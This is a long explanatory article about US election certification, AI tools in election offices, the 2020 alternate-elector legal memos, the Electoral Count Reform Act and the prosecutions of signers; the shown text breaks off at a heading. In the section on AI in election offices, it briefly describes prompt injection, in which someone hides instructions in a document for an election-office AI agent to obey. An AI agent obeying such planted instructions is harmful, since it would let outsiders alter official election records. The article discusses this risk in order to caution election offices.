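# Legal theories for overturning elections, and how AI agents in election administration should respond to them

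## How does a vote count become a final result, and where is AI used already?

Since the 2020 presidential election, most serious attempts to overturn an election result in the United States have come with a legal argument, such as a lawyer's memo, a new rule from an election board, or a claimed power to audit. The arguments were usually novel legal theories, meaning claims that no court or settled practice had accepted and that would have changed or withheld a result. People received these arguments and decided whether to act on them. Vendors now offer election offices AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers with limited step-by-step direction, so software may come to receive such arguments too.

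Suppose a county uses an AI agent to handle the paperwork for certification, the formal act by which officials declare the vote totals official. The agent gathers the figures, drafts the certificate, sends it to the county board for signature and forwards the signed copy to the state. Three days before the legal deadline, the election director, who normally gives the agent its instructions, tells it to hold the certificate back. She attaches a lawyer's memo arguing that the county may wait until the voting machines are inspected. The memo cites real statutes, but no court has accepted its conclusion. If the agent obeys, the county may miss its deadline, but if it refuses, software has overruled a public official on a point of law. Its designers might have built it as a law-following AI, which refuses illegal orders and otherwise serves its principal (the person or body on whose behalf it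 acts). But the agent can only refuse an illegal order if it recognises that the order is illegal. To do that here, it needs to know what certification does and where else a complaint about the machines could go.

### From the ballot to the certificate

Counties run most American elections, though cities and townships do in some states, and each state's election code sets its own calendar. The voter usually marks a paper ballot, which is read by a tabulator, an optical scanner with a counting program. The paper matters when the scanner fails, as happened in Westchester County, New York, on 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections. The fault took much of the day to sort out, and voters handed their ballots to election workers for scanning later, as NPR reported in *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026). Some right-wing commentators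 called the fault a sign of fraud, while the Republican and the Democrat running in the local congressional district both told voters not to let it deter them.

The totals that offices publish on election night are unofficial. Over the following days, local officials carry out the canvass, in which they reconcile and total the votes before certification. *Election Certification Processes and Guardrails* (2026), from the advocacy group Protect Democracy, describes their task as accounting for every ballot cast and making sure that the official results include each valid vote. In Michigan, clerks and county canvassers compare the unofficial results with the paper tapes that the tabulators print. The state's elections director called this "painstaking work" in remarks that CBS News carried in *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies midterm election results* (2026).

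Each county then certifies its results, and the state certifies races that cross county lines. Maricopa County, Arizona, which includes Phoenix, received nearly 1.6 million ballots in November 2026, about 83% of them early ballots. The county posted 99% of its results by the Friday after Election Day and the rest within eight days, and its Board of Supervisors then certified them, according to KJZZ's *Maricopa County Board of Supervisors certifies 2026 election results* (2026). On 23 November elected officials canvassed and certified the returns of all 15 Arizona counties. No county tried to avoid certifying, though some had in 2020 and 2022, according to KJZZ's *Arizona's leaders certify midterm results* (2026).

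States differ in who certifies the final result. Michigan has a four-member Board of State Canvassers, with two Democrats and two Republicans. Utah's board consists of the lieutenant governor, attorney general, auditor and treasurer. In Colorado the secretary of state certifies, and in Texas the governor does so for most statewide races. According to an October 2026 guide from the news site Talking Points Memo, local authorities in Texas canvass within 14 days of the election, the county clerk sends on the certified results within 24 hours, and the governor acts between the 18th and the 33rd day.

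Elections for federal office have an additional stage. After a congressional race, the state sends a certificate of election to the House or the Senate, and each chamber settles disputes over its own seats. According to TPM, the Senate handles these disputes more by custom than by statute, and its Rules Committee has a part in them. In a presidential election, the voters of each state formally choose electors, and the state's executive, normally the governor, certifies who they are. The electors meet in their states in December to vote, and Congress counts their votes in a joint session on 6 January. The Electoral Count Reform Act (ECRA), a 2022 federal law, rewrote the rules for certifying electors and counting their votes.

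### How officials and courts correct errors

The canvass catches clerical mistakes, such as a precinct total entered twice. Many states then audit the ballots. In a risk-limiting audit, officials check a random sample of paper ballots against the reported result. If the sample does not support that result, they examine more ballots, up to a full hand count. This method caps the chance that a wrong outcome goes uncorrected. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017, and all its counties now run one before certification, according to The Fulcrum's *A Democracy Cannot Run on an AI Model*, a 2026 opinion piece by a health informatics researcher.

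A close margin can lead to a recount. Arizona law requires one automatically when the margin is 0.5% or less, which in 2026 triggered a recount in a state House race where one Republican beat another by 0.29%. In Michigan, candidates could still request a recount for two days after the state board certified the results.

A losing candidate who believes that illegal votes or official errors changed the outcome can bring an election contest, a lawsuit in which a judge hears evidence and may correct or annul the result. In many states the time for filing a contest runs from the canvass or the certification, so a board that withholds certification to look into fraud also delays the lawsuit in which a court could test the evidence. If officials refuse to certify, the state, a candidate or in some places a voter can ask a court for mandamus, an order compelling an official to perform a legal duty.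 State courts have generally treated certification as a "ministerial" duty, meaning that officials have no choice over whether to perform it.

Requests much like the one in the county director's memo reached human officials in November 2026. In Utah, a group of Republican voters and delegates wrote to two members of the state board, urging them not to certify because of fears about voting machines. Lieutenant Governor Deidre Henderson, also a Republican, answered that the board could not legally consider the matter but that the legislature could, as FOX 13 News reported in *Utah's Board of Canvassers certifies the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). The state auditor's office had separately checked that the numbers matched. In Michigan, former state senator Patrick Colbeck wanted an audit of a sample of voting systems before the board voted. When a board member asked him for evidence that votes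 had been affected, he said he could not give any without inspecting the machines. The board certified unanimously.

Republicans in six Colorado counties refused to sign. Their refusal had no effect, because Secretary of State Jena Griswold certified the statewide result on 27 November, as Robinson (2026) explained in *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*, and Colorado law lets state officials certify for a county that refuses. In Boulder County, the party objected that the risk-limiting audit had covered only races won by wide margins and that the canvass board could not verify chain of custody, signature checks or software security. David Brown, one of the Boulder Republicans, objected to the limits of the board's review and said he was not claiming evidence of wrongdoing.

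### What AI does in election offices

In early 2026, 16% of local election officials reported using AI in their work, up from 5% in 2024, according to the Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, emailed 8,760 local officials, and 834 answered between 27 January and 26 February. It weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction and gives a margin of error of three percentage points. But fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and the weighting cannot correct for any difference in interest in AI between those who replied and those who didn't. The rise is easier to trust than the exact level because the Center has asked officials about AI in successive years. Its write-up, *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026), reports that use has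 doubled since 2025.

The most common uses were drafting social media posts and press releases, and making graphics. Forty-six percent of officials wanted guidance on AI from government agencies, up from 31% in 2024, while 19% said they did not want such guidance. AI vendors had approached 19% of officials, more than the share who used AI. Sixty-three percent worried that AI would make their jobs harder or more dangerous.

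In *AI in Action* (2026), the U.S. Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that supports election offices, collected cases from officials who had used AI to plan a year of social media posts, assign poll workers to shifts, forecast turnout from five earlier primaries, take minutes and write training material on provisional ballots. One AI-generated transcript of a meeting contained inappropriate words that nobody had spoken. The Commission tells offices to have a person review every output and advises them not to start by using AI for "legal determinations" or "mission-critical processes".

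Other systems answer voters' questions. Broward County, Florida, used a chatbot in 2024 to take phone calls about polling hours and drop-off locations. University of Maryland researchers were testing another in October 2026 (Scriber 2026, *Before the Ballot Box, a Ballot Bot?*). They restrict it to answers it can trace to state or county documents.

Signature matching affects the count more directly, because many states accept or reject a postal ballot based on the signature on its envelope. Ten North Carolina counties piloted signature software on absentee ballots in 2024, though the pilot had no effect on whether any ballot counted. According to a contributor to The Fulcrum, who relied on earlier reporting, the software failed to match about 11% of signatures, and human reviewers approved most of the ones it flagged. If the counties had let the software decide, most of the voters it rejected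 would have been people whose signatures a reviewer accepted. This is a second-hand account of one pilot that had technical problems, so the 11% figure doesn't show how other products would perform. North Carolina legislators were already debating a full signature-verification requirement while the pilot was running, which dismayed a Common Cause lobbyist quoted by WFAE (2024), a Charlotte radio station.

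Election offices also use software to compare voter rolls with other records. The largest current example is SAVE, a federal system for checking immigration status that the Trump administration expanded in 2025 so that states could screen registered voters for citizenship. Although nobody seems to describe SAVE as AI, its errors show what happens when an office acts on a software match. Human Rights Watch, in *US: New Hurdles to Having Votes Counted* (2026), reported that Utah had mailed ballots with only the federal races to more than 4,000 voters who did not answer a letter about their citizenship. North Carolina's election board sent letters to nearly 1,400 flagged voters two days before early voting began, though it later confirmed that all citizens among them could vote.

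### EagleAI

EagleAI (pronounced "eagle eye"), the best-known matching tool with "AI" in its name, may not use AI. Rick Richards, a Georgia doctor, developed it, and conservative activists use it to challenge the registrations of people they suspect have died or moved. The Brennan Center's *Four New Initiatives Driving Mass Voter Challenges* (2024) reports that the tool draws on copies of voter rolls, the Postal Service's change-of-address file, property and business records and web searches, looks for inconsistencies, and fills in a state's challenge form with a few clicks. A program can do this by comparing lists, without machine learning. The Brennan Center noted that Richards had made conflicting statements about whether the software uses AI, while 404 Media's *Inside the Plan to Use AI to Purge Voter Rolls* called it "AI-powered".

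EagleAI's weakness is its data. A change-of-address record may belong to someone who is away for a year, or to another person with the same name. Richards told the election board of Columbia County, Georgia, that he had found 1.4 million typos in roughly 8 million state registrations, but typos are little evidence of who may vote. A spokesman for Georgia's secretary of state told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution in 2023 that EagleAI's data offered "zero additional value" to the state's own checks.

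Officials have responded to EagleAI in different ways. The election board of Bibb County, Georgia, voted down a batch of challenges that an activist had compiled with the tool. "Anybody can make a spreadsheet," one member said, according to OPB's *A data tool being used to challenge voter registrations* (2024). Columbia County's board liked the idea of using EagleAI to research the challenges it received, but the county ran out of time for training and did not use it in the 2024 election. The Brennan Center had objected that a county could end up using EagleAI to judge challenges that EagleAI had generated. Florida's director of elections forwarded to local officials a list of about 10,000 questionable registrations drawn up with the software. According to the Brennan Center, this was the first known case of a state official pressing local ones to act on unreliable lists from citizens.

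### Whether AI counts, certifies or audits votes anywhere

No American jurisdiction appears to let an AI agent do any of these things. Tabulators are computers, but they only apply set rules to marks on paper. Declare News' *AI: A 'Really Smart Intern' for Election Offices?* quotes Bill Gates, a former Maricopa County supervisor who directs Arizona State University's Mechanics of Democracy Laboratory, as saying in 2025 that he knew of no one "suggesting that AI be involved in tabulation". A contributor to The Fulcrum wrote in 2026 that AI was not yet counting votes. Both are informed observers, but neither had surveyed every jurisdiction.

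Albania has come closest. In 2025 its election commission tried image-analysis software alongside the ordinary manual count in one of five municipalities that were electing mayors. Staff held each ballot up to the system, but they were tired and rushing, and the software recorded some votes twice until supervisors made them slow down. It also missed valid votes, for instance when a tick was slightly too large or when handling had worn away the reference lines on the table. According to the Mechanics of Democracy Laboratory's *Country Profile*, the final output matched the manual count almost completely, but party representatives urged the commission to delay releasing it. The manual count provided a check on the software's errors, and the software was hardly an agent, since it only read the ballots put in front of it.

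However, *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026), from the non-profit CivAI, warns that some vendors offer election offices decision-making agents to process paperwork. An agent that reads outside documents is open to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a document for the AI to obey. CivAI urges "extreme caution" before any office gives AI tools the power to change data in its systems. Datagrid, one such vendor, markets agents for tracking ballots and assembling the records that officials review before certification, though its pages leave the decision to reject a signature to a trained reviewer. This advertising is not evidence that any county has bought the product for this purpose. The agent that prepares a county's certificate is therefore still prospective, as are agents that would count or audit ballots. A county that deployed one would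 be starting with both of the things the Election Assistance Commission tells offices to leave for later.

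## How was the 2020 alternate-elector plan presented as lawful?

The election director in the imagined county has a lawyer's memo to justify taking more time, and the plan to keep Donald Trump in office after the 2020 election also began with a lawyer's argument about time. Joe Biden had won 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232, with 270 needed to win. On 14 December 2020, when electors vote, Republicans in seven states that Biden had won signed certificates as Trump electors. Their defenders call them alternate electors, while many prosecutors and reporters call them "fake electors". Two lawyers supplied most of the legal reasoning. Kenneth Chesebro was an appellate lawyer helping the Trump campaign in Wisconsin, and John Eastman was a law professor at Chapman University in California. Lawsuits and a congressional investigation later made many of their memos and emails public, so readers can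 follow how the argument changed from week to week.

### The rules in 2020

The Constitution's Twelfth Amendment covers the counting of electoral votes in one sentence. The president of the Senate, normally the vice president, opens the states' certificates before both chambers, "and the votes shall then be counted". The amendment does not specify who counts the votes or what happens if a state sends two certificates. Several states sent rival certificates after the 1876 election, and Congress set up a special commission to choose between them.

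Congress wrote rules for future disputes over electoral votes in the Electoral Count Act of 1887. If a state settled a dispute at least six days before the electors met, under laws passed before the election, Congress was supposed to treat the decision as conclusive. Lawyers call this deadline the safe harbour. During the count, one senator and one representative together could object to a state's votes, and the two chambers would then debate and vote separately. If a state had sent more than one return and the chambers disagreed about them, they had to count the electors whom the state's executive had certified. The Act defined the grounds for an objection poorly, and its clause on rival returns was a single very long sentence. An older provision, from 1845, let a state's legislature appoint electors after election day if the state had "failed to make a choice", but did not define failure.

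### A precaution in Wisconsin

James Troupis, a former judge who led Trump's challenge in Wisconsin, asked how long the courts could spend on a recount. On 18 November, in *The Real Deadline for Settling a State's Electoral Votes* (2020), Chesebro answered that they had until 6 January, when Congress first counts electoral votes. But the Constitution requires all electors to vote on the same day, and Congress might refuse votes cast late. In 1857, Congress debated for two days without settling whether to count the votes of Wisconsin's electors, whom a blizzard had delayed by a day. Trump's electors therefore had to vote on 14 December, he argued, in case a court later ruled for Trump. They could do so without any state official, since electors sign and send their own certificates, and a governor's certificate could follow once the dispute was over. Wisconsin law suited the argument because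 it barred the state from issuing a certificate of election until recount appeals had ended.

This was a defensible argument. Nobody would have to count Trump's votes unless a court, or "perhaps" the legislature, decided that he had won. The mention of the legislature mattered because the next day Chesebro (2020), in *possible strategy on whether Legislature can select the Trump electors*, used the 1845 provision to dispute written advice from the legislature's own attorney that it could not reverse the voters' choice. According to a timeline by the online law journal Just Security, he had already sent Troupis thoughts on 15 November about how state legislators could make findings that Trump's supporters in Congress could use on 6 January to cast doubt on Biden's votes. So the precaution may never have been his only purpose.

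### From preserving a lawsuit to stopping the count

By 6 December, Chesebro (2020), in *Important That All Trump-Pence Electors Vote on December 14*, thought that the campaign could keep Biden below 270 on 6 January if Trump's electors voted in all six contested states and each state still had a lawsuit pending that might plausibly succeed. Vice President Mike Pence would also have to claim the sole power to count the votes and treat anything to the contrary in the 1887 Act as unconstitutional. In the November memo, a court ruling would have made the Trump votes valid. Under the new plan, an unfinished case was enough for Pence to hold back Biden's votes, even if Trump had not won any of the lawsuits.

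Chesebro calculated the electoral count under two scenarios. If Pence stopped at Arizona, Trump would lead 12–0, since only Alabama and Alaska come earlier in the alphabet. If Pence instead left the six states to the end, Trump would lead 232–227. Either way, Biden would have to ask the Supreme Court for help. Chesebro accepted that the Court would probably rule that Congress, not Pence, resolves disputes over the votes, but he thought the delay would keep attention on alleged abuses and allow more time for litigation. He called the strategy "bold, controversial" and added that he was "not necessarily advising" it. In the same memo, he proposed telling the public that the electors' vote on 14 December was a routine measure.

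He had some support for that description. Two prominent liberals, Van Jones and Larry Lessig, had written on CNN's website on 4 November that both parties' electors should meet in Pennsylvania if the count was still unsettled. But they assumed that the state had not yet certified a result, and by 14 December all seven states had certified Biden's electors.

On 9 December, Chesebro reviewed each state's rules in *Statutory Requirements for December 14 Electoral Votes* (2020) and acknowledged that no state had certified any Trump elector. He called Nevada "extremely problematic" because its secretary of state had to oversee the vote and could accept votes only for the winner of the state's popular vote, and he suggested that the electors might meet without that official. In Georgia and Pennsylvania the governor had to approve any substitute, so he wanted every elector to attend in person. The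 next day he sent the November memo to a contact in Arizona as the rationale for voting there. *Dec. 14 vote by Arizona Trump-Pence electors* (Chesebro, 2020) explained that he had removed the memo's early references to Wisconsin. The memo's argument had depended on a recount and a statute in Wisconsin that had no equivalent in Arizona.

Talking Points Memo's *The Ideas Man* reports that Kenneth Chesebro told Troupis on 8 December that Pence and Republican senators could extend the count for days, perhaps until 20 January, when the president's term ends. CBS News reported that on 13 December, before the alternate electors had voted, he sent Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani notes on his "President of the Senate" strategy. Under the strategy, Talking Points Memo reported, Pence would step aside because he was a candidate, and Senator Chuck Grassley, or whoever else presided, would make judgments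 about the "conflicting votes" that the alternate electors were to create.

After Georgia charged him over the plan, Chesebro returned to the November argument. In *Consolidated Motions in Limine* (2023), he maintained that he had believed the 1887 Act allowed a "contingent" slate to meet, vote and send its votes to Congress. The November memo partly supports this, because its plan could have worked within the Act, but the plan in the December memo required Pence to set the Act aside. According to Just Security, the Trump votes would have failed even if Congress had followed the Act, because it required Congress to count the electors whom the states had certified.

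### Hawaii in 1960

The precedent behind the word "routine" was the 1960 contest between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon in Hawaii. The governor certified that Nixon had won the state by 141 votes. On 19 December, the day set for electors to vote, Kennedy's electors met and cast their votes although the result was still in dispute. A court ordered a statewide recount the same day and later found that Kennedy had won, by 105 votes in Chesebro's account (the usual figure is 115). The governor signed a new certificate, which reached Congress on the morning of 6 January 1961. Nixon, presiding as vice president, proposed counting the votes for Kennedy "without the intent of establishing a precedent", and nobody objected.

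The 1960 Hawaii case resembled 2020 in some ways. Kennedy's electors had no governor's certificate when they voted, and Congress still counted their votes. They also signed papers that unconditionally described them as duly appointed, which is a fair point in favour of the Trump electors whose certificates made the same claim.

But in Hawaii a judge had ordered a recount of a 141-vote margin, whereas Arizona, the closest of the seven states in 2020, had a margin of more than 10,000. Before Congress met, a court found that Kennedy had won Hawaii and the governor certified his electors. No court or governor did the same for Trump in any of the seven states. Nixon's role supports the plan even less, since he gave up votes he could have tried to keep, and the other members consented. So Hawaii supports the November memo's advice that electors vote in case a court later rules for them, but it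 does not support a vice president withholding certified votes without such a ruling.

### What the certificates declared

Pennsylvania's signers wrote the Hawaiian condition into their document. The *Certificate of the Votes of the 2020 Electors from Pennsylvania* (2020) took effect only if a final court order, or another proceeding prescribed by law, recognised them as the state's electors. In *Republican Electors Cast Procedural Vote, Seek to Preserve Trump Campaign Legal Challenge*, the Pennsylvania GOP called this a "procedural vote" to preserve legal claims and denied wanting to contest the will of the voters. Allegheny County Republicans had insisted on the conditional wording, according to a newspaper report relayed by TribLive, a Pittsburgh news site. New Mexico's signers also made their votes conditional on a later finding that they were the rightful electors.

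The signers in Arizona, Georgia, Michigan, Nevada and Wisconsin declared outright that they were "the duly elected and qualified electors". When the watchdog group American Oversight published the certificates, it pointed out that none of these five included any sign that the state had certified someone else. The office of Pennsylvania's attorney general suggested that the conditional wording in that state's certificate might spare its signers a criminal investigation. The National Archives' *2020 Presidential Election Unofficial Certificates* lists all seven documents as unofficial.

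The condition is useful because anyone can check it without taking a position on the Twelfth Amendment. On 6 January, a clerk or a program that reads court dockets could have checked whether a court had recognised Pennsylvania's alternate electors. No court had, so under that condition their votes were void.

### Eastman's two memos

Eastman made no such distinction in his memos. In the two-page *January 6 scenario*, circulated on 23 December after Chesebro had edited it, he began by stating that seven states had sent "dual slates of electors". Pence would open the certificates in alphabetical order, put off Arizona and the other disputed states, and at the end announce that those seven had no validly appointed electors. Because the Twelfth Amendment requires a majority of the electors "appointed", removing the seven states' 84 votes would cut the total from 538 to 454 and the majority to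 228, and Trump would win by 232 to 222. If Democrats insisted on 270, Pence would agree that nobody had a majority and send the choice to the House of Representatives, where each state delegation has one vote and Republicans controlled 26 of the 50.

This arithmetic fails if the two conditional certificates, from Pennsylvania and New Mexico, are read as written. Had Pence counted Biden's 25 electoral votes from those states and excluded only the other five states, Biden would have had 247 of 479 votes, seven more than the 240 needed for a majority. The plan would then have had only its fallback in the House.

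Eastman expanded the argument to six pages on 3 January, also under the title *January 6 scenario*. He listed alleged violations of election law, such as drop boxes in Wisconsin and machine checks of signatures in Nevada, and then set out how the count might go. Biden won by 306 to 232 in every scenario that followed the 1887 Act. Trump won if Pence claimed sole authority over the disputed votes. In another scenario, Pence adjourned the session so that state legislatures could investigate and, relying on the old "failed election" clause, appoint new electors. Eastman acknowledged that Biden would still win if the legislatures found too little fraud to change the result. The Claremont Review of Books, a conservative journal, describes this appeal to the legislatures as his proposal.

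The strongest argument for the plan is that the Twelfth Amendment doesn't say who decides which papers are votes. Someone has to, and the vice president is the only official named in its sentence on counting. Eastman added that John Adams and Thomas Jefferson had settled disputes over their own elections while vice president. He also objected that the Act had the two chambers decide disputes separately, though the Amendment mentions only a joint meeting. Another of his objections was that the Act ranked a governor's certificate above a state legislature, though Article II gives legislatures control over how electors are appointed. Serious scholars had doubted parts of the Act well before 2020. Chesebro had cited the liberal law professor Laurence Tribe for the principle that one Congress cannot dictate how a later one carries out its constitutional duties.

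Even if the 1887 Act is invalid, it doesn't follow that the vice president decides. Congress could decide, and Chesebro's own footnote in November had concluded only that the new Senate could set its own rules. Eastman had made a similar criticism in October 2020, in comments on someone else's draft letter to Trump. He wrote that nothing in the Amendment suggested the president of the Senate "gets to make the determination on his own". The House January 6 Committee's *Hearing on the January 6th Investigation* (2022) made those comments public, along with an email of 19 December in which he called the Trump electors "dead on arrival in Congress" without certification from their states.

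Four days after that email, Eastman (2020) treated the same electors as proof of a dispute. In *Draft 2, with edits*, he told a Trump adviser that having "multiple slates" showed the uncertainty of either one, and that this "should be enough". The lawyers had arranged the second slates themselves, so the slates were not independent evidence that anyone doubted the result. Eastman also agreed with Chesebro that Senate hearings on the Act could invite opposing views, and preferred that Pence "act boldly and be challenged". He expected the courts to stay out under the political question doctrine, under which judges leave some disputes to the other branches.

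### Why Pence refused

Greg Jacob, Pence's counsel, first discussed the vice president's powers with him in early December. Jacob (2022) recalled in his *Written Statement of Gregory F. Jacob* that by 23 December his staff had reviewed the records of every electoral count since the founding. *Analysis of Professor Eastman's Proposals* (Jacob, 2021), written for Pence on 5 January, the day before the count, listed the provisions of the Electoral Count Act that the plan to adjourn would violate. The Act required Congress to take the states in order and finish each before starting the next. It also required the presiding officer to call for objections, left the two chambers to decide between rival slates, and limited each recess to one night. Eastman did not deny any of this, because he thought the Act unconstitutional.

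Jacob based his reading of the Constitution on the views of Justice Joseph Bradley, who cast the deciding vote on the commission of 1877. Bradley had concluded that the president of the Senate has "merely ministerial" powers and cannot order an investigation outside Congress. The day before, a federal judge had rejected a similar claim that state legislatures must certify presidential elections, placing it "somewhere between a willful misreading of the Constitution and fantasy".

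Jacob's memo is more persuasive because it concedes that if a legislature in a disputed state had certified its own slate, there would have been a "strong argument" that the Act's rules for rival returns applied, and a reasonable one that the Constitution favoured the legislature's choice. But no legislature had done so, and Eastman acknowledged that most of the Republican majorities had signalled they would not. Jacob predicted that Pence would probably lose in court. If the courts refused to hear the case, Jacob wrote, Pence would be in a standoff with both chambers of Congress and most of the state legislatures, with no neutral body to end it.

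Jacob and Eastman argued for up to two hours that day. According to Jacob's sworn testimony to the House January 6 Committee, Eastman agreed that the Supreme Court would reject his theory 9–0 and that Jefferson's example did not help him, because nobody had disputed that Jefferson won Georgia in 1800. Asked whether Al Gore could have used the same power in 2000, or Kamala Harris could use it in 2024, Eastman said that neither could, but that Pence should. This account relies on Jacob's memory, and Eastman was not a witness at the hearing. Eastman's public account was milder: he told CNN that he had advised Pence to delay the count rather than declare Trump the winner, according to the ABA Journal. That is consistent with what Jacob remembered of a meeting on 4 January, but Jacob's handwritten notes from the next morning begin with a request that the vice president "reject" the electors.

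Pence's advisers disagreed about whether the text of the Twelfth Amendment was clear. Jacob thought the relevant sentence was badly drafted, and relied on its history and on how unlikely it was that the framers would let one candidate choose the winner. J. Michael Luttig, a retired federal judge who also advised Pence, told the committee that the sentence was perfectly clear. Both concluded that the vice president could not choose the winner, so Pence did not have to resolve their disagreement.

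On 6 January, Pence (2021) wrote in *The Vice President's Letter to Members of Congress* that he shared the concerns about irregularities and welcomed objections from members, but would not claim "unilateral authority" over which votes to count. His office had also rewritten the script for the session to tell the public that each state had sent only one duly certified slate. A mob that had chanted for his hanging broke into the Capitol and interrupted the session. Congress returned that night and finished the count.

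### What the Electoral Count Reform Act changed

Congress passed the ECRA in December 2022, and many of its provisions address a particular step in the memos. The Act makes the vice president's role in the count "solely ministerial" and denies the presiding officer any power to accept or reject electors alone or to settle disputes over them. The presiding officer opens only papers from electors appointed under a state's official certificate. That rule would have kept the seven alternate certificates out of the count.

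An objection now needs signatures from one-fifth of each chamber, or 20 senators and 87 representatives if every seat is filled, instead of one member of each. In January 2021, only six senators voted to sustain the objection to Arizona's votes and seven the objection to Pennsylvania's, though more than 120 representatives supported each one. The new rule would probably have stopped both objections in the Senate, unless senators who voted against them had been willing to sign for the sake of a debate. Members may object only because a state did not lawfully certify its electors or because an elector's vote was not "regularly given". Complaints about drop boxes or signature checks do not easily fit either ground. Both chambers must still agree to throw out any vote.

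The Act also allows the number of electoral votes needed for a majority to fall only if a state fails to appoint electors, or if both chambers find that it did not lawfully certify them. A presiding officer can no longer lower the total number of electors to 454 by announcement, as Eastman proposed.

Each state's executive must certify the electors at least six days before they meet, under laws that the state passed before election day. In 2024 the deadline was 11 December, according to Protect Democracy's (2024) guide to certification in Pennsylvania. The certificate is conclusive in Congress unless a court requires a different one before the electors vote. This removes much of the reason for a precautionary slate. Hawaii's 1960 judgment came after the electors had voted, and under the Act a state court's judgment that late would no longer replace the governor's certificate. The Act has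 in effect moved Chesebro's "real deadline" from 6 January to mid-December.

To make the earlier deadline workable, the Act speeds up federal court review. A presidential or vice-presidential candidate with a federal claim about a state's certificate can bring it before a panel of two appeals judges and one district judge. Supreme Court review is also expedited so that a final ruling can come before the electors meet.

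Finally, Congress repealed the "failed election" clause. A state can now extend its voting period only because of "extraordinary and catastrophic" events beyond its control, and only under a law it already had. A legislature that dislikes a result can no longer declare the election a failure and appoint electors afterwards.

### What the Act leaves open

The greatest remaining risk is now in the states. Because the governor's certificate is conclusive, a governor who signed for the losing candidate on the last permitted day would leave the courts six days to correct it. The fast federal route only speeds up claims that a candidate already has under federal law, so many disputes about state election rules would stay in state courts, which might be slower. The Act gives no direct remedy against a county board that withholds its totals before the governor has anything to sign, so any remedy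 depends on state law.

Congress also left "regularly given" undefined. One-fifth of each chamber could try to force a debate about fraud by objecting on that ground, but rejecting a vote would still take a majority in both chambers. Kamala Harris, who had lost the election, presided over the first count under the new rules in January 2025. Nobody objected, so the count did not test this approach.

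Chesebro's objection to the 1887 Act, that one Congress cannot bind the next, applies equally to the 2022 ECRA. Jacob supported changing the law but doubted that this would achieve much by itself. He told the committee in his written statement that the statutes had already been clear in 2020, and that objections by members of Congress in 2001, 2005 and 2017, made mostly for show, had given Eastman "a well-worn road" to point to. A lawyer willing to call the 1887 Act unconstitutional could write the same about the ECRA, and whoever received the memo would again have to decide whether to act on it.

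## Did relying on a lawyer's advice protect the participants?

Lawyers encouraged people to sign the Trump certificates in December 2020, and prosecutors in five states later charged signers, or the lawyers and aides behind them. By December 2026 no trial jury had heard any of these cases. Judges in Michigan and Nevada threw out the charges because they saw too little evidence of criminal intent, and in Michigan the lawyers' advice was part of the reason. The Georgia case ended after a court removed the prosecutor, and Arizona's stalled over what its grand jury had seen. Wisconsin is prosecuting the advisers but has not charged the signers.

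### How the defence works

A defendant in a fraud case may use the advice-of-counsel defence, arguing that a lawyer told him the conduct was legal. American courts word the test differently, but they generally look for four things. The defendant must have told the lawyer every important fact. He must have sought the advice before acting, because later approval cannot have shaped his decision. The lawyer must not have had an improper interest, such as a part in the scheme. And the defendant must honestly have relied on the advice and followed it, which rules out someone who shops around for a lawyer willing to say yes. He normally also gives up the confidentiality of those conversations, so prosecutors can find out what the lawyer told him.

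The defence undermines proof of intent. Fraud and forgery require an intent to deceive or defraud, and a person who sincerely believes a lawyer's assurance may lack that intent. The defence is far less useful against charges that require only a deliberate act, because a mistake about the law is generally no excuse. The advice also does not change the legal status of what the person did. A taxpayer who leaves out income because her lawyer wrongly called it exempt may avoid a conviction for tax evasion, but she still owes the tax.

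### Michigan and Nevada: rulings on intent

In July 2023 Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, a Democrat, charged 16 signers with eight felonies each, including forgery. She dropped the charges against one of them, James Renner, in return for his cooperation, but his testimony helped the other 15. Renner said he had not known how the electoral process worked and that "we were told this was an appropriate process", according to the Associated Press' *Michigan Republican accused in fake elector plot testifies* (2024).

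On 9 September 2025 Judge Kristen Simmons refused to send the 15 to trial. "This is a fraud case, and (you) have to prove intent," she said (Bridge Michigan). She recalled Renner's evidence that party leaders and lawyers at the signing had vouched for the process, and noted that relying on lawyers' advice tends to refute criminal intent (Davidson 2025, *Judge*). She also said the defendants "sincerely believed" there had been serious irregularities (Michigan Public 2025). She did not consider the intent of Kenneth Chesebro, Rudy Giuliani or Trump himself, because the state had not charged them in this case.

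Simmons was weighing the advice as evidence about intent, at a stage where the defendants had to prove nothing. Under the full defence, the signers would have had a harder time on at least one point, because the lawyers who reassured them at the signing meeting were working for the losing candidate. By his own account, Renner wanted the certificate used only if Trump became the legal winner, but he also believed that the Senate could receive both slates and choose between them. The certificate itself did not make its use conditional on Trump becoming the legal winner.

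Nessel announced in March 2026 that she would not appeal. She cited the resources the case would take and the strict standard an appeal would have to meet, according to Mauger's *Michigan AG Dana Nessel won't appeal false Trump electors decision*. Her office maintained in a report that the signers had done wrong but called it "fundamentally unjust" to keep pursuing people who had not designed the plan, according to Bridge Michigan. The Michigan prosecution is therefore over, though some of the signers have said they intend to sue Nessel.

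Nevada charged six Republicans, including the state party chairman, Michael McDonald, with forgery-related offences and with offering a false document for filing. Judge Mary Kay Holthus dismissed the case in 2024 because she considered Clark County the wrong venue. The state refiled in Carson City, but prosecutors later dropped that version to return to Clark County. The venue dispute did not concern what the defendants had believed.

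Holthus did reach that question on 13 August 2026, when she dismissed the case a second time, for lack of evidence that the six had meant to deceive officials. She relied on their openness more than on any lawyer's advice. WXXI News' *Judge drops Nevada case against electors accused of forging certificate* (2026) reports that they had signed outside the legislature in a ceremony broadcast online and had announced their purpose, which their lawyers called "political theater". Holthus also found that prosecutors had kept evidence favourable to the defendants from the grand jury, a procedural fault that would matter even if their intent were clear. In the last reported step, the attorney general's office said it would appeal.

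The signers' openness is good evidence that they were not trying to pass off a counterfeit to a clerk, but it is weaker evidence that the certificate was harmless. This is because the plan in Chesebro's December memo needed a second set of papers for Mike Pence to point to, and papers signed on camera would have served. The plan did not depend on fooling Pence, who knew which electors the states had certified. This may be why forgery was an awkward charge. According to Votebeat (2025), Simmons thought that Michigan's forgery counts had more to do with property crimes than with the facts before her.

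### Georgia and Arizona: no ruling on good faith

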